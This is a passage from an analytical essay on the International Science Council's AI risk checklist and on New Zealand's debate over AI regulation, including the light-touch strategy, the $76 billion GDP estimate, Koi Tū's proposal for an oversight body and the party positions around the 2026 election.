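Gluckman and Sridhar deliberately gave the checklist's items no weights. They write that no single consideration should be a priority and that users should examine all of them, even if some prove irrelevant within minutes. Gluckman compared this to the checks a pilot must complete even when expecting no problem. In Koi Tū's announcement, he also explained why the checklist is so broad. People used to worry that a technology might produce a weapon, he said, and now they must also consider its effects on mental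 health, society and democracy, which industry alone can't do.

The guide also notes that values differ between regions and cultures, and that these differences affect whether people accept a given use of AI. A fixed set of weights would therefore be wrong for many of the countries that might use it. Sridhar hoped that a shared list would instead give structure to a subjective debate and help opposing groups find common ground.

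The comparison with a pilot's checklist only partly supports this. Each item on a pilot's list has a known correct state, and a serious fault keeps the aircraft on the ground. The ISC checklist can stop an official from overlooking an issue, but it doesn't set a threshold for what is acceptable.

Suppose a trial of the school chatbot finds that it raises the marks of the poorest pupils but reduces how much all pupils write for themselves. These findings fall under public education and human development on the checklist, which gives the ministry no way to weigh one against the other. A minister who already wanted the chatbot could cite the first finding, an opponent could cite the second, and both could truthfully say they had followed the ISC's framework.

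Elected politicians should decide how much unaided writing to give up for better marks among poor children, because a scientific body has no special authority to make that choice. But the ISC could have left the decision to ministers and still made it harder to avoid. It could have required users to state which considerations they ranked highest and why, to publish the completed list, and to name in advance any answer that would stop the project. The ministry might decide, for example, that it won't release a chatbot to children until someone has tested how it responds to a pupil in distress. The guide suggests that governments use the framework to "define appropriate risk thresholds", but it gives no method for doing so and no example of a threshold.

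An unranked list still reflects choices about what to include. This one has nine criteria on data and two on the environment, and it drops the general question about equity. A hurried official who gives each item the same few minutes will spend much longer on file formats and model types than on energy use.

### How far it reaches catastrophic risk

The guide acknowledges that some harmful consequences of AI "could be existential in magnitude" and finds enough credible expert concern to justify "a relatively precautionary approach". The people it thanks for advice or feedback include Martin Rees and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher. It does not say what any of them recommended.

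Several criteria bear on such risks: how autonomous a system's actions are, whether it has military as well as civilian applications, whether its failure would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether anyone can predict sudden jumps in its capabilities. These are sensible subjects, but the questions are too general to separate a dangerous system from an ordinary one. For example, a translation tool and a model that can help someone design a weapon both count as dual use because both have military applications.

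The guide contains no usable test, which would name a dangerous capability, a way to measure it, and the action that must follow if a model has it. The 2023 draft came slightly closer, with a question about whether methods existed to deal with "unforeseen emergent properties", meaning abilities that developers did not plan or expect. The 2024 version omits those words but still warns that some properties may become apparent only after release.

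Gluckman's preference for judging technologies in specific contexts is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It works for the school chatbot, where most of the harm depends on who uses it and how. But a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous before anyone has proposed an application, and someone who stole it could use it in ways no ministry had assessed. The guide tells users to distinguish a platform's development from its applications, but it provides no separate procedure for the platform.

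### Use of the checklist, and the ISC's later work

No documented case is known of a government, UN body or company using the checklist to reach a decision. This is weak evidence that none has, since an agency could fill in the spreadsheet without publishing it. Still, more than two years after the launch, a completed example would be the obvious way to show that the framework works. The guide refers to establishing a "validated" common taxonomy, but the only validation it describes is consultation.

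The guide also notes that its categories broadly match the risks in a 2023 interim report by a UN advisory body on AI, but doesn't claim to have influenced that report. Gluckman was also active in international discussions of AI governance. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Manhattan Declaration* (2024) lists him under both his ISC and Koi Tū titles. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”* described the declaration as a ten-point call for scientific cooperation, transparent research and responsible development, sponsored by Bengio and the social scientist Alondra Nelson.

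In 2025 and 2026, much of the International Science Council's published work on AI was about its use in science. The council's *Types of AI and their use in science* (2025) explained the main techniques to researchers and policymakers. Its *ISC AI Call for Input Feedback* (2026) described a project with publishers and research-integrity groups to agree on how researchers should disclose their use of AI. The partners planned three rounds of consultation, the first from December 2025 to February 2026. According to SARUA's *Searching for a common global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*, they tested a draft position on concrete cases at a conference in Vancouver in May 2026, then opened a second round with a survey. The disclosure project is narrower than the checklist and has a better chance of changing behaviour, because journals can require authors to comply.

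AI governance in the wider sense returned at the ISC's meeting in Beijing in October 2026. The Xinhua reporter 温 (2026), in *国际科学理事会中期会员大会聚焦以科技应对全球挑战*, counted more than a thousand delegates from 88 countries and regions, and listed responsible AI as one of three themes. On 21 October, two days before Gluckman handed over the presidency, the meeting issued a Beijing Science Declaration. China News Service's 孙 (2026), in *《北京科学宣言》发布*, set out its five commitments on AI:

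- common norms for using AI in research, adapted to each discipline
- AI in science that serves the public interest and creates no new digital divides
- shared rules and ethical principles to keep AI safe, fair, explainable and accountable
- governance based on evidence, with social scientists involved from the start
- wider international cooperation through training and shared knowledge

The fourth commitment is close to the checklist's purpose because it calls for attention to social, economic, environmental, cultural, psychological and ethical effects as well as technical ones. But the five are high-level principles of the kind that Gluckman had said in 2024 were easy to write and had little practical effect. 孙's account does not mention the checklist, which could have given these principles some practical content.

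The UN has set up something close to the independent assessor that the ISC decided not to become. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres announced that the General Assembly had appointed 40 experts to an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Two UN bodies and a UN office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and Guterres mentions no role for the ISC in the selection. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, according to a United Nations transcript. The only visible link between the panel and the ISC's framework is Bengio himself, who is thanked in the acknowledgements of both checklists.

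The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) sorts its findings into seven domains, including the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, and individual flourishing. These overlap heavily with the checklist's categories, but this is poor evidence of influence because any broad survey of AI's effects would probably produce a similar list. The panel also treats agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, as a "step change" for governance. The 2024 checklist covers this with a few general questions about autonomy and human involvement.

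## Rules and oversight for AI in New Zealand

New Zealand has no AI-specific law, and in July 2025 the government decided not to introduce one. Its light-touch approach relies on existing law and voluntary guidance. Koi Tū has not asked for an AI act, but it wants an independent body to check how the government uses data and AI. This goes further than what ministers have offered, though many New Zealand academics want more.

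### The case for a light touch

MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects the country to gain most from AI by quickly adopting other countries' models in farming, health and education, because building a large general-purpose model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already apply to firms that use AI, and Parliament can amend them when a problem appears. Businesses that don't know what rules are coming tend to wait, so a promise of stable policy should encourage them to invest.

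*Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the Cabinet paper behind the strategy, added that New Zealand's rules should be no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries. There was some urgency because 68% of New Zealand's small and medium-sized businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38% in Australia.

Waiting also has advantages for a small country, which can see what the European Union's AI Act achieves and copy the parts that work. Penny Simmonds, the technology spokesperson for the governing National Party, said in October 2026 that New Zealand should be "fast followers of good practice" and warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026).

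The claim about uncertainty is the weakest part of this case. In a survey that MBIE cites, 43% of businesses not using AI gave lack of expertise as their main reason. Also, some of the uncertainty is about how current law applies to AI, and a new statute could settle that just as well as guidance.

### Where the $76 billion comes from

The strategy's best-known number is the $76 billion that generative AI could add to annual GDP by 2038. It comes from *New Zealand's Generative AI opportunity* (2024), a report by Microsoft, which sells AI products, and the consultancy Accenture, which did the modelling. Accenture examined more than 19,000 tasks in 400 occupations and estimated that generative AI could automate 14% of the tasks and help workers with another 24%, freeing 275 hours a year for the average worker. It then simulated how workers would move between jobs and applied the resulting productivity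 gain to a forecast GDP of $495 billion.

| Scenario | Time to full adoption | What happens to workers | Extra annual GDP by 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5 years | Some lose their jobs and can't find others | $39 billion |
| Central | 15 years | Everyone finds work, sometimes in worse jobs | $76 billion |
| Upside | 10 years | Everyone finds work, more often in good jobs | $102 billion |

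The Cabinet paper presented the central estimate as a maximum, "up to $75 billion". The estimate assumes that AI causes no unemployment. The strategy is meant to speed up adoption, but the scenario with the fastest adoption produces the smallest gain, because in it firms use AI only to automate work and workers can't adapt their skills.

Accenture did not compare light regulation with heavy regulation, so its $76 billion figure is not evidence for either. Microsoft and Accenture list public trust among six conditions for achieving the gains, and they include transparency about how organisations use models to make decisions. Sorenson's *Unlocking New Zealand's $3.4 billion AI advantage* presents a later Microsoft-backed estimate, which puts the gain from AI applications and data centres at $3.4 billion by 2035. This estimate counts different things, so it is not a revision of the $76 billion,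 but such totals depend heavily on what the modellers include.

### Koi Tū's argument for an oversight body

In *Moving in parallel*, Lala, Erwin and Gluckman (2026) focus more on state power than on growth. They argue that data and AI have made citizens more visible to the government. Their main example is the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), a research database in which the national statistics agency, Stats NZ, links de-identified records from many public agencies. People can't realistically opt out of providing much of this information, because they need doctors, schools and income support.

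Citizens now find it harder to see how the government makes decisions. When an agency turns someone down for support, that person may never learn which records or which algorithm counted against them, and officials may struggle to explain the decision too.

Social licence is the public's continuing acceptance of what an institution does. The term came out of the mining industry in the 1990s, after a series of disasters damaged the industry's reputation. A government wins a mandate at an election but has to keep earning social licence between elections. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, Lala and colleagues distinguish trust, a judgement citizens make, from trustworthiness, a quality of the institution. An agency is trustworthy if it is honest, competent and reliable. But citizens can't watch an agency match records or run a model, so they need someone independent to check on their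 behalf.

At present, government agencies mostly assess their own use of AI. The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand is a public commitment by agencies to use algorithms fairly, ethically and transparently. Agencies also have a framework for AI in the public service and a toolkit for assessing an algorithm's likely effects. Lala and colleagues report that an independent review of the charter's first year found that agencies had largely had to interpret and carry out its commitments on their own. The consultancy Taylor Fry wrote that review in 2021, before the public service had generative AI tools, so it may not reflect how agencies work in 2026.

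Newer evidence comes from MBIE, which signed the charter and wrote the national strategy. Pennington (2026) reported in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* that an internal AI council had told the ministry in about May 2025 to write a policy on responsible use. Staff and their union made almost 90 submissions, and some objected that the draft neglected Māori rights over data. In March 2026 the ministry dropped the policy without telling staff, to "normalise" AI and manage it through existing technology oversight.

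That same month, seven people at the ministry tested Microsoft's Copilot for drafting ministers' replies to letters from the public. The assessors found that it saved time but also made things up, and that most staff accepted the first draft or changed little. They still relied on "robust" human review to limit the errors, and recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within two years. MBIE told Pennington that these were not its own recommendations and did not say whether it had accepted them. The public learned this through an official information request that the ministry took more than 100 working days to answer, five times as long as it should have. The trial was small and involved only one ministry, but this kind of self-assessment worries Koi Tū.

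Lala and colleagues want Parliament to consider a body with a legal mandate across government. It would:

- review high-impact uses of data and AI
- check how agencies use impact assessments
- keep a public register
- publish its findings
- recommend that agencies correct, pause or stop harmful uses

The Privacy Commissioner and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public agencies, would keep their present roles.

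Suppose a ministry uses a model to rank applicants for emergency housing. Today the ministry can assess its own model, and a family that is turned down sees only the refusal. With a public register, the family's lawyer could find out that the model exists. The oversight body might discover that the model gives lower rankings to people who have moved often, including many who are fleeing violence, and recommend a pause. The minister could reject the recommendation but would have to defend that decision in public. The family would gain no new right to an explanation or an appeal.

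Lala and colleagues don't define "high-impact", though the definition would affect what the body reviews. Drafting letters would probably not qualify, so the body might never have looked at MBIE's trial. They also don't say who would appoint the body's members or what it would cost.

### Adoption and oversight together

Koi Tū's emphasis has varied with its audience, but its basic position has changed little since it became independent. Victoria University of Wellington's *AI and Society Seminars in 2025* (2025) includes the abstract of a lecture Gluckman gave on 30 April 2025, two months before Cabinet approved the strategy. He wrote that the government had set up the IDI without independent oversight, and that the need for such oversight had since grown. He also wrote that AI could make policymaking much more efficient and that the country had invested too little in it.

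Sridhar's foreword to the AI Forum's *AI in Action* (August 2025) is the most enthusiastic of these statements. The AI Forum is an industry body with more than 230 member organisations, and Amazon Web Services was among the report's sponsors. Sridhar called AI "integral" to a step change in productivity and saw a "clear transition from curiosity to conviction". The survey behind the report had only 166 valid responses, over two-fifths of them from professional, scientific and technical firms, so it is a poor guide to the whole economy. She also wrote that the country must confront the risks "head-on" and adopt AI responsibly, but she did not mention a regulator or an oversight body, and she wrote nothing that a minister would be likely to dispute.

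By April 2026, Koi Tū was emphasising oversight. In a submission on a bill to change the census, Koi Tū (2026) opposed relying mainly on records that agencies already hold. It argued that the IDI had effectively become a population register without the public discussion that such a register needs. In a Stats NZ survey, only 22% of people reported a good understanding of what happens to their data after the agency collects it, and a third said they would be more willing to take part in surveys if they knew more. Such stated intentions are limited evidence, but they support the link Koi Tū draws between openness and cooperation.

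Koi Tū objected to agencies "marking their own homework" and asked Parliament to reconsider a Government Data-Use Oversight Board made up of trusted New Zealanders. The September commentary added the public register and the power to recommend a pause. Both documents treat oversight as a condition for using AI more widely, as Gluckman had in his lecture, and neither argues against adopting it.

The idea is older than Koi Tū. Lala and colleagues support their proposal by citing a report on data analysis and social policy that Gluckman's office published in June 2017, when he was the prime minister's adviser.

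### Three positions

An open letter from more than twenty AI experts went further than Koi Tū. In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, the letter's writers and some of its signatories broadly favour rules that grow stricter as risk rises, and several back a national oversight body. They differ on the details. Chris McGavin, who co-wrote the letter, would accept either a new act or changes to existing ones, while Ali Knott, a professor of AI, sees no need for New Zealand to write its own act governing how multinational companies develop AI.

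| | Light touch | Koi Tū | Open letter's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Slow adoption | Government power that citizens can't see | Harm from both public and private AI |
| Legal change | Amend existing laws as needed | A statute for an oversight body | Binding rules scaled to risk |
| Who checks | Existing regulators, and agencies themselves | An independent body, for government use only | Regulators or a national body, for private firms too |
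| Response to harmful uses | Existing legal remedies | Public recommendations | Enforceable duties |

Existing law leaves some gaps. Cassandra Mudgway, a legal academic and co-author of the letter, told the Science Media Centre that the offence of making an intimate visual recording requires the victim to be somewhere they could reasonably expect privacy. A sexual deepfake shows a scene that never happened, so there is no such place. In May 2026 a bill on deepfakes from Laura McClure, an MP for the governing ACT party, passed its first reading. Parliament can therefore deal with gaps one at a time, as ministers say, although this was McClure's own bill and not the government's.

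The Cabinet paper from the Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology includes a comment from the Privacy Commissioner. The commissioner saw no need for AI-specific regulation yet, but said that known gaps put New Zealand behind its peers and proposed updating the Privacy Act. Many of the outside groups that MBIE consulted also wanted the government to do more, mainly through policy development and investment.

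Some academic reaction to the strategy was favourable. In the Science Media Centre's *NZ's first national AI strategy released*, Adrian Clark of the University of Canterbury said the strategy's focus on applying AI was sensible, but wanted more detail on ethics and jobs. Andrew Lensen, who later co-wrote the open letter, replied that principles without legislation and enforcement would not prevent harm.

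Johniel Bocacao, a researcher who also worked at the state accident insurer, ACC, comes closest to contradicting Koi Tū. In the abstract of an October 2025 talk at Victoria University of Wellington, he called existing rules for government AI "surprisingly robust", though not perfect. Koi Tū could accept that and still want its oversight body, because the public can't tell from good rules alone whether agencies follow them. But if Bocacao is right, the body should mainly check compliance, and there is less need for it to write new rules.

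Recommendations may not be enough, because ministers could ignore them as easily as the findings of Koi Tū's proposed risk authority. But making them binding would let an unelected panel shut down a benefits system, a decision that belongs to ministers. Parliament could instead leave the decision with ministers but require an agency to suspend any use that the body finds harmful unless the minister publishes reasons for continuing.

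Koi Tū's plan does not cover private firms. The body could not examine a bank's lending model or an employer's software for sorting job applications, and it could do nothing about the platforms and chatbots that Gluckman and Sridhar blame for damaging the information environment. The open letter's supporters want rules to cover these uses. McGavin said, for example, that a spell checker should face few requirements and a facial recognition tool many more. Knott would leave oversight of AI developers to coalitions of countries and have New Zealand govern how people use AI within its borders.

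A large advantage of the narrow scope is that the main argument for light-touch regulation barely applies. An oversight body for government would not make companies less certain about the law or discourage them from investing in New Zealand. The government also has powers that companies lack, and people who dislike its methods can't switch to another provider. Ministers could still object to the cost or to slower public services. Lala and colleagues say a well-designed body need not slow responsible innovation, but offer no evidence.

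### The 2026 election and Koi Tū's influence

Tukaki (2026) reported in *Calls Grow for New Zealand to Establish a National Office of AI* that Australia's new national AI agency had revived debate in July 2026 about whether New Zealand needed its own office. The parties disagreed before the November election. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) promised an Office of AI, under a senior minister, to coordinate work across government. National did not want a separate office, and ACT's leader, David Seymour, wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas.

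The Greens' proposals came closest to Koi Tū's. According to News Wire, the party proposed public registers of the AI systems that agencies use, audits of high-risk algorithms, and an office that would grow into an independent commission. The Greens would also let people challenge or opt out of decisions made with AI, which Koi Tū's plan does not. Labour's proposed office would be less independent because it would sit inside the prime minister's department.

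The election on 7 November produced a hung parliament. Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026) described Christopher Luxon as caretaker prime minister. Chapman (2026), in *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*, reported on 1 December that National, ACT and New Zealand First needed the Opportunity Party to govern, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely before the new year. There is therefore no new government to respond to Koi Tū's proposal, and no minister in the old one is known to have responded. Meanwhile, agencies are expanding their use of AI. Pennington reported that the outgoing government wanted to cut almost 9,000 public sector jobs, largely through more "aggressive" use of AI.

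The overlap with the Greens' plan is not good evidence that Koi Tū influenced it. Public registers and independent regulators are common proposals in other countries, and the plan came out on 12 October, only weeks after Koi Tū's commentary. Labour published its plan on 9 September, so the party must have written most of it before the commentary could have had much effect. The open letter is a likelier source for Labour's office, since it was addressed to Luxon and Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, and called for a national body. Gluckman's years of arguing for oversight may have made the idea more familiar to all the parties, but only a citation, official advice or a record of a meeting would show that they did.

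Ministers had more direct access to his advice than the opposition did, but they have not acted on it. The July 2025 strategy did not provide the separate oversight that his science advisory group had recommended three months earlier.
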